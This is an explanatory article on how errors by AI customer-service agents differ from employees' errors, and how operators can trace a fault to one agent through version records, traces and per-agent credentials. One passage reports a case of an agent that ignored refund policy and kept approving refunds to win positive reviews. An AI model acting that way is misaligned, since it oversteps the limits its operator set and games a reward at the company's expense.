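# How errors by AI customer-service agents differ from human errors, and how to find the agent that is malfunctioning

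## What an AI customer-service agent is and what it means for one to malfunction

An AI customer-service agent is software that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and can act on their accounts, such as by looking up orders, changing addresses or paying refunds. It uses a large language model, a program that learned from a vast body of text to produce replies a fragment at a time. The company that deploys the agent and is responsible for it is the operator, and the company that makes the model, usually a different firm, is the provider. Agents make mistakes, as employees do, but a defect in an agent repeats across conversations until somebody notices it. An operator with dozens of agents first has to work out which one is defective, or whether the fault is in something they all share.

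Older chatbots mostly answered questions, while AI agents can also take actions such as issuing refunds. An agent with the wrong refund policy can give customers bad advice, as a chatbot would, but it can also pay refunds it shouldn't or withhold ones it should pay.

### Deployment since 2024

The best-known early case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that launched a customer-service assistant running on OpenAI's models in early 2024. That February, Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. OpenAI's customer profile, *Klarna*, says the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, including refunds and returns, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%. These are Klarna's own figures on its supplier's website, and the closest to an error rate is the drop in repeat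 inquiries. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant that year, found it limited but safe. It recited the help documents, did not invent things, and quickly passed him to a person, according to Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost in organising its service, and that the result was "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported the interview and his plan to recruit people again. Klarna kept the assistant running. Later that month an article by March (2025), *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reported that the assistant was doing the work of 800 staff, handling simple requests while people handled complex ones. By November the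 company's figure was 853, according to CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025). The episode is weak evidence either way about whether such agents fail, though people often cite it as proof that they do, because Siemiatkowski's reported remarks include no count of mistakes.

Many figures on adoption come from firms that sell agents, but Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) is independent of them. It draws on 9,251 responses from April and May 2026. In the survey, 19.2% of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year, and 28.2% of those used it for virtual agents or chatbots. Multiplying the two shares gives about 5% of all Canadian businesses, up from 3% a year earlier. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the figure is about 14%. The category includes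 chatbots that only answer questions, so the share with agents that can act on an order is presumably smaller.

In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI in some business function around the turn of the year. Customer service was not among the three most common functions. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer-service leaders and found that their AI spending had grown by 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%. Customers' use of company chatbots, however, had not measurably changed since 2022, according to another Gartner survey reported in IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (2026).

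It is much harder to find out how often these agents malfunction. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey in which 74% of companies had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent. But Sinch, which commissioned the survey, sells communications infrastructure to such companies, and "rolled back" could mean anything from briefly returning to an earlier version to abandoning the agent.

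### One refund request, step by step

This example uses an invented online clothes retailer, and all its numbers are invented too. The retailer runs 40 agents, each with its own market or queue. A customer writes to agent 17 to ask for a refund on a coat that arrived 20 days ago and does not fit.

A customer's message opens a session, which is one run of the agent with one customer. The operator's software assembles a block of text for the model. It contains the instructions (how to address customers, what the agent may do, when to pass a case to a person), a description of each available tool, the customer's message, and any notes from the customer's earlier contacts. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole block at every step, with anything new added at the end.

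The text goes to a server that runs the model. The model usually outputs a request for information before it replies, and here it requests a search for the refund policy. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method for such searches. Software converts the query and the stored documents into lists of numbers, called vectors, and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. This comparison doesn't take dates into account, so last year's refund policy is about as similar to a question about refunds as this year's. Unless the operator has removed or filtered out the old policy, the search may well return it.

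Once the policy is in the text, the model calls the order system by writing a short structured message with the name of the tool and the order number. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the delivery date and the price. If the policy allows a refund and the agent has permission to pay that amount, the model makes another call to pay it and writes a reply to the customer. If the amount is over the agent's limit, or the instructions reserve the case for staff, the agent hands the conversation to a person.

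The whole process takes perhaps five calls to the model, and short chains like this are typical. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners across many industries and included 20 interviews with deployment teams. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the results: 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model rather than retraining one. Most operators, then, write the instructions and supply the documents for a model they rent.

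### The parts that can carry a fault

Each part of that chain can be defective while the rest work properly, and the damage spreads differently depending on which it is.

| Part | Example of a fault | Contacts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer version follows the refund instructions less strictly than the old one | Those of every agent on that version |
| Instructions | An edit deletes the line that sends injury complaints to a person | Those of every agent with that text |
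| Knowledge documents | The document store holds last year's refund policy | Those of every agent that searches the store |
| Tools and permissions | The order system returns the dispatch date in place of the delivery date | Those of every agent that calls the tool |
| Stored memory | A note from an earlier contact wrongly lists a customer as a business buyer | That customer's later contacts |
| Server | One machine runs the model with a wrong setting and garbles some replies | Whichever sessions land on that machine |

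Wang and colleagues instead sort the anomalies inside a single agent by what went wrong during the task, into those of reasoning, planning, action, memory and environment. This suits someone reading through one failed session, but an operator who has to repair the agent also needs the division by component, because components are what the operator can replace. The categories in the two divisions do not match one to one. For example, an outdated document can lead the agent to reason soundly from a false premise and then carry out the wrong action correctly.

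### Fault, error and harm

A fault is the underlying defect, such as an outdated document. An error is a contact that goes wrong, where a contact is one customer request from first message to close. Harm is what somebody loses as a result.

Suppose the retailer changed its refund policy in the spring, lengthening the return period from 14 days to 30 and no longer refunding the original delivery charge. Agent 17 then loads the old policy document, which leads it to make three kinds of error. It refuses the man with the coat the refund he is owed on day 20, leaving a required action undone. The reason it gives him is also a false statement. When a second customer asks how long she has to decide about a dress, the agent says 14 days, a false statement she may act on. When a third returns shoes on day five, the agent refunds the delivery charge as well as the price, which is an action against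 policy. A contact that ends in any of these three ways counts as a serious error.

Quite different faults can also cause the same kind of error, and they would look much alike to the customer. In the case Ivanova recalls, Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy, and the airline had to pay the customer despite arguing that it was not responsible for what the chatbot did. Agent 17 faithfully applies a real policy that was correct until the spring.

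Faults do not always produce errors, and harm can occur without an error. An outdated document about gift cards is a fault, but it produces no errors until somebody asks about gift cards. If the woman with the dress sends it back the same afternoon, the error leaves nobody worse off. A customer whom the agent correctly refuses on day 40 has lost money even though there was no error. The operator also cannot count on the software to report errors. Wang and colleagues point out that a task can run to completion and still deliver a wrong answer. In all three of agent 17's errors, the search returns a document, the order system responds, and no alarm for technical failures goes off.

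Even an agent that is working properly makes some errors. Customers write ambiguously, two policies overlap, or the model misreads a date. Such errors have many small causes rather than a single one to repair, so one bad contact is poor evidence of malfunction. An agent malfunctions when a fault raises its rate of serious errors above the rate it would have without the fault. If the fault has been there since the first day, the operator has no fault-free period for comparison and has to compare the agent with similar ones instead.

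### Why "which agent?" is harder than "which employee?"

When a customer complains about a human employee, the name on the contact usually identifies the person to talk to. "Agent 17" is the name of a configuration, which is a particular model with particular instructions, tools, permissions and documents. Many copies of it run at once. If agent 17 takes 500 contacts of twelve minutes each over a ten-hour day, about ten unconnected sessions are open at any moment.

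Two of those sessions differ only in the customer's input, any stored memory about that customer, and the server that runs the model. (Identical requests can also get different answers, since most systems choose each fragment of a reply with some randomness.) The cause of a bad contact may therefore be specific to one session, such as a false note in a customer's record. It may be the configuration, in which case every session of agent 17 has the fault. It may be a server, in which case the errors appear under the names of several agents whose configurations are all fine. Or it may be a component used by the whole fleet, which is all the agents that one operator runs. A local fault is confined to one agent, while a shared fault is in a component that several or all agents use.

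AI customer-service agents normally share components. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes five live agents at a financial company, all built with one framework, that handle card delivery, debt management, credit limits, card management and product explanation. An error in a document about card delivery would probably affect only the card-delivery agent. A defect in the framework could affect all five on the same day, and a manager who reviewed the complaints agent by agent would see what looked like five separate problems.

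An agent's behaviour can also change when its configuration has not, or appears not to have. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 voice and video interviews conducted by one AI agent and found that its reliability shifted materially between the changes recorded in its change log. The paper is preliminary and covers a single agent that does a different job, and such shifts could come from the provider, the servers or the people the agent talks to. Still, finding no recent change to agent 17's configuration does not rule out a change in its behaviour.

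### The invented retailer's numbers

Each of the retailer's 40 agents handles 500 contacts a day, for a total of 20,000. On a normal day, 2% of contacts end in a serious error, or ten per agent and 400 across all 40. The 2% rate keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate for any real company.

Then agent 17 loads the outdated refund policy, and its serious error rate rises to 6%. It now makes 30 serious errors a day, 20 of them because of the outdated policy, while the other 39 agents perform as before. The fleet's daily total rises from 400 to 420, and its error rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. Agent 17 still handles 470 of its 500 daily contacts without a serious error, because most customers ask about something other than the terms that changed.

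## How its errors differ from an employee's

An employee who misreads a refund policy can cost a customer the same amount as agent 17 did by applying an outdated one. The differences between employee and AI errors appear only over many contacts.

### How many customers a fault reaches

Three quantities, multiplied together, give the number of customers a fault affects:

customers affected = contacts per day × share of contacts the fault touches × days until detection

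If an employee handles 50 contacts a day and has misread a rule that matters in one out of ten, she gets five wrong each day. If nobody notices for ten days, she affects 50 customers. If all 40 of the retailer's AI agents had the same rule wrong, they would mishandle 2,000 of their 20,000 daily contacts and affect 50 customers in 36 minutes, assuming that contacts arrive evenly around the clock. Agent 17's outdated policy affects fewer customers, because only that agent uses it and it causes errors in only 4% of the agent's contacts. At 20 customers a day, the error takes two and a half days to affect 50.

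This comparison makes employees look safer than they are, because the retailer would need 400 of them to handle 20,000 contacts a day. If a training course taught all 400 the wrong rule, they would also affect 2,000 customers a day. The number of customers affected depends on how many contacts rely on the same reading of the rule. That number is 50 a day for one employee's own misreading, 500 for a document in agent 17's store, and 20,000 for a document that the whole fleet uses.

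The last factor in the formula depends on how the operator finds out about the fault. Suppose that one affected customer in ten complains and that a manager investigates after five complaints. The fault will have affected 50 customers on average, whether it is the employee's or the fleet's, because the fleet's complaints come in faster. But if faults are found only in a weekly review, one that starts just after a review will have affected 35 of the employee's customers by the next, or 14,000 of the fleet's. Similarly, if customers take three days to notice that something is wrong, the employee affects another 15 people in that time and the fleet another 6,000.

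### Errors that arrive together

On a normal day the retailer's agents handle 20,000 contacts and make serious errors in 400 of them. If each contact has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 20, so roughly two days in three have between 380 and 420 errors. At the opposite extreme, all 20,000 contacts go wrong on one day in fifty and none go wrong on the other 49. Both cases average 400 errors a day, so the yearly error rate would be the same. A small team can correct 400 contacts a day, but not 20,000 at once.

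Real operations fall somewhere between the two, and the correlation between errors, written ρ (rho), shows where. It is 0 when the failure of one contact gives no information about another, and 1 when contacts always fail together. For N contacts that each fail with probability p, and with the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the total is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The bracket equals 1 when the errors are independent. With 20,000 contacts and a ρ of only 0.01, it is about 201, and the standard deviation grows from 20 errors to about 280. Dividing N by the bracket gives the effective number, which is how many independent contacts would have an error rate that fluctuates as much:

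effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here it is about 100. However large N becomes, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ (for any positive ρ).

The same formula works for a group of agents answering the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in possible answers and the price serves as the group's estimate. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and each question had one true answer and one false one. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. A market of 40 copies was still no more accurate than a single copy.

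Part of this correlation came from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer graders prefer. It raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in one Tulu 3 model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger model from the same family. The correlation was 0.44 between copies given different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and 0.40 between models from different families. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

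Using 0.70 for the retailer would be a mistake. The traders all faced the same question at the same moment, whereas the retailer's agents talk to different customers about different things, and two contacts may share little besides the components behind them. The experiment's questions also concentrate on popular misconceptions, which Begin and colleagues acknowledge may inflate the figure. The experiment is more relevant to an operator who plans to have a second agent check the first, because a copy of the first agent will tend to miss the same things.

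A model from another provider may be a better check, but is unlikely to be an independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

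*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares one author with that study, disputes how to interpret such numbers. Two independent test-takers will both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so they will fail together more often than their average scores predict. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Most of the apparent correlations shrank, and some became slightly negative.

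In Jo and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, the correlation almost vanished when they analysed only OpenAI's models, because the method treated whatever those models all got wrong as difficult. The correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared as they added other companies' models. The method can therefore miss the similarity among very similar models when it analyses only those models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement, so any figure for how correlated models are depends on the choice of baseline.

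This dispute matters to an operator choosing a remedy, but not to one who only wants to know how many errors a bad day could bring, since the total is the same whatever the reason. If agents fail together because customers' requests are hard, employees would probably struggle with the same requests, and a different model might not help much. If they fail together because the models are alike, using employees or a different model could help. The Tulu 3 comparison is some evidence that similarity between models plays a part, since the correlation rose after the extra training even though the questions stayed the same.

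### Passing and failing the same task

An agent can also handle the same request correctly in one session and wrongly in the next. The usual test for this is τ-bench (tau-bench), a simulation of customer service first published in 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing an order, and the agent has to meet that goal by conversing and calling tools while following a written policy. The results include pass^k, the share of tasks the agent completes in all of k separate runs, as distinct from pass@k, the share it completes in at least one.

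Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their runs. One always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. The other has a 90% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second agent looks better on pass@8, with nearly 100% against 90%. A programmer who can discard failed attempts may reasonably care about pass@k. In customer service, each customer normally gets one run, so the operator needs to know whether eight people with the same problem would all get the right answer, and pass^k is closer to measuring that.

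Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A model that succeeds all five times scores 1, as does one that fails all five times. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new releases, although it improved more on τ-bench than on a test of general assistance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

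Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it. Some variation remains even then, because server load can change the order of the arithmetic, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which word the model picks. Many models were also sensitive to phrasing, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might produce different results. The models handled technical failures, such as a tool timing out, much better.

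Employees are also inconsistent, but a manager can ask an employee why she treated two identical requests differently. An AI agent would also answer fluently, but it has no memory of the earlier session unless the operator's software supplies the record.

It may seem odd that agents can be inconsistent and still make correlated errors. The two properties are in fact opposite ends of one scale. If an agent completes a share p of its runs, and ρ is now the correlation between two runs of the same task, then

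pass^2 = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

An agent with a 90% success rate has an 81% chance of handling the same request correctly twice (pass^2) if its attempts are independent (ρ = 0), and a 90% chance if they always have the same outcome (ρ = 1). When a perfectly consistent agent gets a request wrong, it fails every customer who makes that request, but the operator can reproduce the failure on the first attempt. An inconsistent agent fails only some of those customers, and it may well succeed when the operator retries the request. Most agents probably fall in between, handling some requests correctly nearly every time and others only some of the time.

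*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports recent τ-bench scores, after translating the test into Japanese and correcting some of the test's defects. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of runs completed, averaged over three runs per task. The English rows use the corrected scoring but keep the original tasks.

| Model | Language | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
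| Claude Fable 5 | Japanese | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Japanese | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Japanese | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | English | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (a small model) | Japanese | 24.0 | 6.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | English | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

These scores are averages, which don't determine pass^k. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.5% on retail tasks. If it always fails the same 15.5% of them, its pass^3 is also 84.5%, but if it is equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^3 is about 60%. The scores also don't contradict the retailer's hypothetical error rate of 2%, because the test's designers chose tasks with several steps and awkward rules, while many real customers only want to know where their parcel is.

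The test has had serious defects. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The benchmark's maintainers have since revised it, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In one kind of invalid task, the simulated customer doesn't know which of several payment cards to use, so the agent has to guess and passes only if it picks the card in the answer key. This makes a good agent look inconsistent. However, bad tasks don't seem to explain the inconsistency, since Rabanser and colleagues found no reliable improvement in consistency when they dropped the faulty ones.

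The scoring was also flawed, because the software treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical problem, retried it up to three times, and left the run out of the average if the problem persisted. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline runs that way and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures, it scored 28.7%. The stronger models' scores changed much less. Steel.dev's *τ-bench leaderboard* also cautions anyone comparing published results that the prompt, the tool descriptions and the number of runs vary between the organisations that submit scores.

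### Errors that set off no alarm

As with agent 17's errors, a wrong answer that arrives on time sets off no technical alarm and may even look like a success. Noticias RCN's *La inteligencia artificial puede fallar sin que su empresa lo note* describes an imaginary assistant that still confidently cites a returns policy that changed months ago, while the company's dashboard shows the conversation as handled.

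An employee who isn't sure of a rule may hesitate, look it up or ask a colleague, which gives somebody else a chance to notice the problem. A model tends to answer anyway. A commentator who emailed Fortune about a malfunctioning support assistant at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, warned that without the right constraints such a system will "confidently" fill gaps with unsupported information. An employee who has misread a rule will also sound sure of herself, because she doesn't know she misread it.

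Asking a model to rate its confidence can also give the operator some warning of errors. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent do this after finishing a task, and recent models' ratings matched their actual success rates better than older models' ratings did. On τ-bench, the newer models were also generally better at rating their failures below their successes. An operator could have people review the contacts with the lowest ratings first. This would probably not expose agent 17's fault, because the agent found an official policy and applied it correctly, and nothing in the conversation gave it a reason for doubt.

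Customers are even less likely to report errors that favour them. A customer may complain if agent 17 wrongly refuses a refund, but has no reason to if it gives back a delivery charge that the retailer no longer refunds. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the simulated τ-bench conversations for four kinds of violation, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common.

One real case may show how far such errors can go, although the public account has few details. In March 2026, CNBC reported that a customer-service agent had ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. According to Digital Today, the source was Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity. *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, a blog post by Todd, adds that a customer who received one of these refunds left a positive review, and the agent kept approving refunds to get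 more positive reviews. The post says this continued for weeks before anybody caught it, but at least one fuller retelling of the CNBC report doesn't mention how long it lasted, so that detail may not come from IBM.

The story as it circulates does not name the company, give the number or cost of the refunds, or explain how a review could have changed the agent's behaviour. For a good review to lead to more refunds, something must have carried the review back to the agent, such as stored memory, an instruction to seek good ratings, or retraining on conversations that customers had liked. Each would be a different fault with a different repair. The case plausibly illustrates an error that pleases everyone who might have reported it, but it isn't evidence of how often such errors happen or how long they last.

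### Where employees fail in the same way

Employees' errors can have shared causes too, because employees attend the same training, read from the same scripts and work towards the same bonuses. If the IBM story is accurate, a call centre that paid its staff for good reviews could have produced much the same result without any AI. Agents' errors differ most from human errors when the human error is one person's misunderstanding, and much less when the mistake comes from head office.

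Some difference remains even then, because people don't apply a script uniformly. If the retailer gave 400 employees last year's refund policy by mistake, some would remember the new one and others would check. A few would notice customers quoting different terms from the website and tell a manager. The retailer would therefore give fewer wrong answers and find the mistake sooner. Agents that load the same document have no record of the newer policy unless the text they receive includes it.

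The same uniformity makes repair easier. Once the operator has replaced the document and confirmed that every agent now loads the new version, later sessions will use it. Retraining people takes longer. If a correction reaches 90% of the 400 employees on the first day, the other 40 will each keep giving five customers a day the wrong answer, or 200 customers in total. However, a mistake in the new document would reach all 20,000 contacts the next day.

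To find out whether agents' errors are more alike than employees' errors, a researcher would have to give the same contacts to a group of each and grade the answers in the same way. Kim and colleagues cite a broadly similar comparison on creative tasks, a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. That is weak evidence about refunds, where there is usually a right answer and good employees ought to agree. The result would also depend on which employees were chosen, since 400 fresh from one training course would look more alike than 400 hired from different companies. Jo and colleagues note that any human baseline commits the researcher to a particular group of people and a particular idea of diversity.

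The comparison is even harder when employees use AI themselves. In *The Flattening*, an essay for a student prize at Cambridge, Hatmi (2026) argues that employees defer to AI output even when it is wrong, so they make the same mistakes. He also argues that hiring with AI narrows the range of people who might have judged differently. For a customer-service operator, the danger is greatest when an AI agent hands a conversation to a person. If the retailer's staff look up refund terms with an assistant that searches the same documents as agent 17, a customer who asks for a person may get the same wrong answer again.

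## What to record for each agent

Many of the facts that identify a faulty agent are easy to record during a session but may be impossible to recover afterwards. Suppose agent 17 and the employee who takes over from it both quote last year's refund terms. Weeks later, the operator can see that both mistakes came from the same document only if its software recorded which document each of them used. Without that record, the mistakes will look unrelated.

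### One refund, recorded in full

The record below is for the customer who returned shoes on day five and got back a delivery charge that the retailer no longer refunds. The retailer and the entries are fictional.

| Field | Entry for this contact | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent 17 | Which configuration handled the contact? |
| Contact and session | Contact 88214, session 1 of 1 | Which messages belong to the same request? |
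| Start and end | 12 May, 10:02 to 10:14 | Did this happen before or after a given change? |
| Model | Version of 3 March | Had the model changed? |
| Instructions | Version 31 | Had somebody edited the instructions? |
| Server or region | Western Europe; server unknown; provider's request numbers kept | Do the errors cluster on certain machines? |
| Policy search | Query: "delivery charge refund". Result: refund policy, version 6, section 4 (out of force since 31 March) | Which rule did the agent have in front of it? |
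| Order lookup | Tool version 12, order 5507. Result: shoes €80, delivery €5, arrived 7 May | Which facts did the agent have? |
| Refund payment | Tool version 9, order 5507, €85. Result: paid | What did the agent do? |
| Reply | Full text | What did the customer learn, rightly or wrongly? |
| Final state of the order | Returned, €85 refunded, read from the order system at 10:20 | What did the contact change? |
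| Handover | None | Did a person take over, and why? |
| Later events | No complaint or reversal by 11 June | Did anybody object to the outcome or undo it? |

Versions are easy to record wrongly. A model name such as "latest" can refer to one version in May and another in June, so the operator should store the version the provider names in its reply, which may differ from the one the software requested. Somebody may also edit a document without changing its version number. Storing a hash, a short code computed from the text, can reveal such edits because changing even one character produces a different code. The instructions need the same care because, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent's work depends strongly on the prompts it receives beforehand, a stage that people who maintain conventional software can mostly ignore.

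A policy search may return five passages when the agent needs only one. The software should store all five, and the operator can also require the agent to name the rule it is applying whenever it calls the refund tool. An operator that rents a model usually can't see which server ran it, but many providers return a request number with each reply and can use that number to look up the server.

The final state should come from the order system, because the agent's closing message may be wrong. If a payment call times out after the money has gone out, the agent may report a failure or pay again, and only the order system will show whether the customer received €85 or €170.

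*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper about high-risk uses of AI, argues that current logs focus on items such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, while many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation, oversight and repair between people and AI. In customer service, that is a reason to record why the agent handed a case to an employee, what summary the employee received and what the employee then decided. For example, an employee who repeats the old 14-day limit from agent 17's summary is passing on the agent's error.

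Each complaint needs a link to the original contact. A complaint usually opens a new contact, and a different agent may take it. Without the link, a complaint about one agent may count against the agent that took the complaint.

### Without the document version

If the record of the policy search omitted the version number, it would show only that agent 17 consulted "refund policy" and paid €85. The agent might have read an old policy correctly or misread the current one. It might have followed an instruction to be generous about delivery charges, or the order system might have reported the charge as part of the price. Running the search again might not show which of these happened, because somebody may have replaced the document since then.

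Recording the policy version also lets the operator list the affected customers. In ten days the old policy causes about 200 serious errors among agent 17's 5,000 contacts. One query returns every contact in which the agent used version 6 after 31 March, and the earliest of these shows roughly when the fault began. The same query across the fleet shows whether any other agent loaded the document. Without version records, staff would have to read refund contacts one by one, and they could not always distinguish errors caused by the old policy from the misreadings that happen anyway.

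A stored copy of the retrieved passage would show which version the agent used in a single contact. Searching thousands of copies for small differences in wording is slower than searching for a version number, but storing copies is far better than recording neither.

### Traces and spans

Software engineers already have a format for records like this one, called a trace, which lists the steps of a session in order. Each step is recorded as a span. A span covers, for example, a single model call, and holds its start and end times, its details, and the identifier of the larger step that contains it. The shoe refund would have one span for the whole session and, inside it, one span each for the policy search, the order lookup, the payment and every model call. If the agent's software sends the trace's identifier with every tool call, the order system can log its work under the same identifier.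 An engineer can then follow the €85 from the customer's message to the payment system.

These records are hard to search together if each agent's software uses its own field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, is developing shared names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover events, metrics, model calls and agents' steps. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend that the span name for a model call combine the operation and the model that the software requested, so the name doesn't establish which version replied.

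OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August (Boyu Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The conventions' status was still "Development", so field names may change again. Greptime (2026) lists the earlier changes, several of which matter for finding faults. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results and more detail about tool calls, and version 1.40 added a span for document searches.

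That renaming can cause trouble in a mixed fleet. Monitoring software that used version 1.36 or earlier keeps using it until somebody switches on the experimental version. Two agents may therefore record the same provider under different field names, and a search for one name will miss the other agent. The operator can avoid this by choosing one version for the whole fleet and translating older records into it. The operator will probably also need to add its own fields, such as the final state of an order, which OpenTelemetry allows.

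### Separate credentials for each agent

Traces come from the software that runs the agent, and they can be incomplete or wrong. The order and payment systems keep their own logs, which are a useful check if they record which agent acted. Companies often give automated software a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. If all 40 agents share one service account, the payment system will record their refunds under the same name. Anyone investigating a rise in refunded delivery charges will then have to match refunds to traces by order number and time, and won't be able to identify the agent behind a refund that has no trace.

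If each agent has its own credentials, the payment system's log shows that agent 17 paid the €85, whatever the trace contains. The operator can also limit each agent to the permissions its queue needs, and can withdraw agent 17's permissions without stopping the other 39 agents.

Agent 17 runs many sessions at once, so a credential for the agent alone does not distinguish them. One solution is to issue a short-lived token, or digital pass, at the start of each session. The token identifies both the agent and the session, and it can limit the session to one customer's orders. The disadvantage is that somebody has to issue, renew and revoke 40 sets of credentials.

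The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on the identity of AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking an agent's actions to its own non-human identity. The proposal would build on existing standards such as OAuth, which issues tokens that grant limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity.

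Their paper is a draft and contains many more questions than answers, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof. It focuses on agents for companies' internal work, such as managing calendars or writing software, and leaves public-facing agents for possible later work, so any resulting guidance may not suit customer service exactly. NIST took comments until 2 April 2026 and received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on 10 November about the next steps.

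### The agent's own explanation

If an engineer finds the €85 refund and asks agent 17 why it refunded the delivery charge, the agent will have no memory of the session. It can only produce a plausible reason from the transcript, much as it would for another agent's transcript.

An explanation the agent wrote during the session is somewhat better evidence than a later one, because nobody had yet questioned the payment. But it still comes from the same model, which cannot reliably report the calculations behind its choices. The agent could cite section 4 of the policy without having retrieved it, or give a sensible reason for a payment that had a different cause.

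Ordinary software records the agent's tool calls as they happen, so if the record shows a request to pay €85 and the agent's message mentions €80, the operator should believe the record about the amount. The tool calls don't prove why the agent chose that amount. But if the agent retrieves version 6 of the policy and then pays exactly what that version allows, that is strong circumstantial evidence that it relied on version 6. The operator can test this by rerunning the request several times with only the policy changed.

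The explanations are still worth storing because they can suggest where to look first, and an explanation that contradicts the recorded actions is a reason to examine the contact.

### Storage, sampling and personal data

Text takes up little space. If each model call involves 40 kilobytes of text and each contact takes five model calls, the retailer's 20,000 daily contacts produce about 4 gigabytes a day, or 1.5 terabytes a year. If 30 of the 40 kilobytes are instructions and tool descriptions that rarely change, the retailer can store those once per version and refer to them by number, which cuts the total to about 1 gigabyte a day. Voice recordings take up much more space, about 115 gigabytes a day for 20,000 twelve-minute phone calls at ordinary telephone quality.

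Some operators will want to keep only a sample of traces. A random tenth is enough to show roughly how often agents across the fleet make errors, but not to identify all the customers to compensate. Of the 200 people whom the old policy affects in ten days, about 20 would be in the sample, and the operator might have no way to find the other 180. Keeping only the contacts that led to complaints would not help much, since the customer with the shoes has nothing to complain about.

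A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every contact, with identifiers, versions, tool calls, amounts and final state, and to keep the full text for less time. At 2 kilobytes per contact, the short records come to about 40 megabytes a day. After 30 days, say, the operator could delete the full text of all but a random sample and any disputed contacts. The random sample should be marked as such, because an error rate calculated from the disputed contacts would be far too high.

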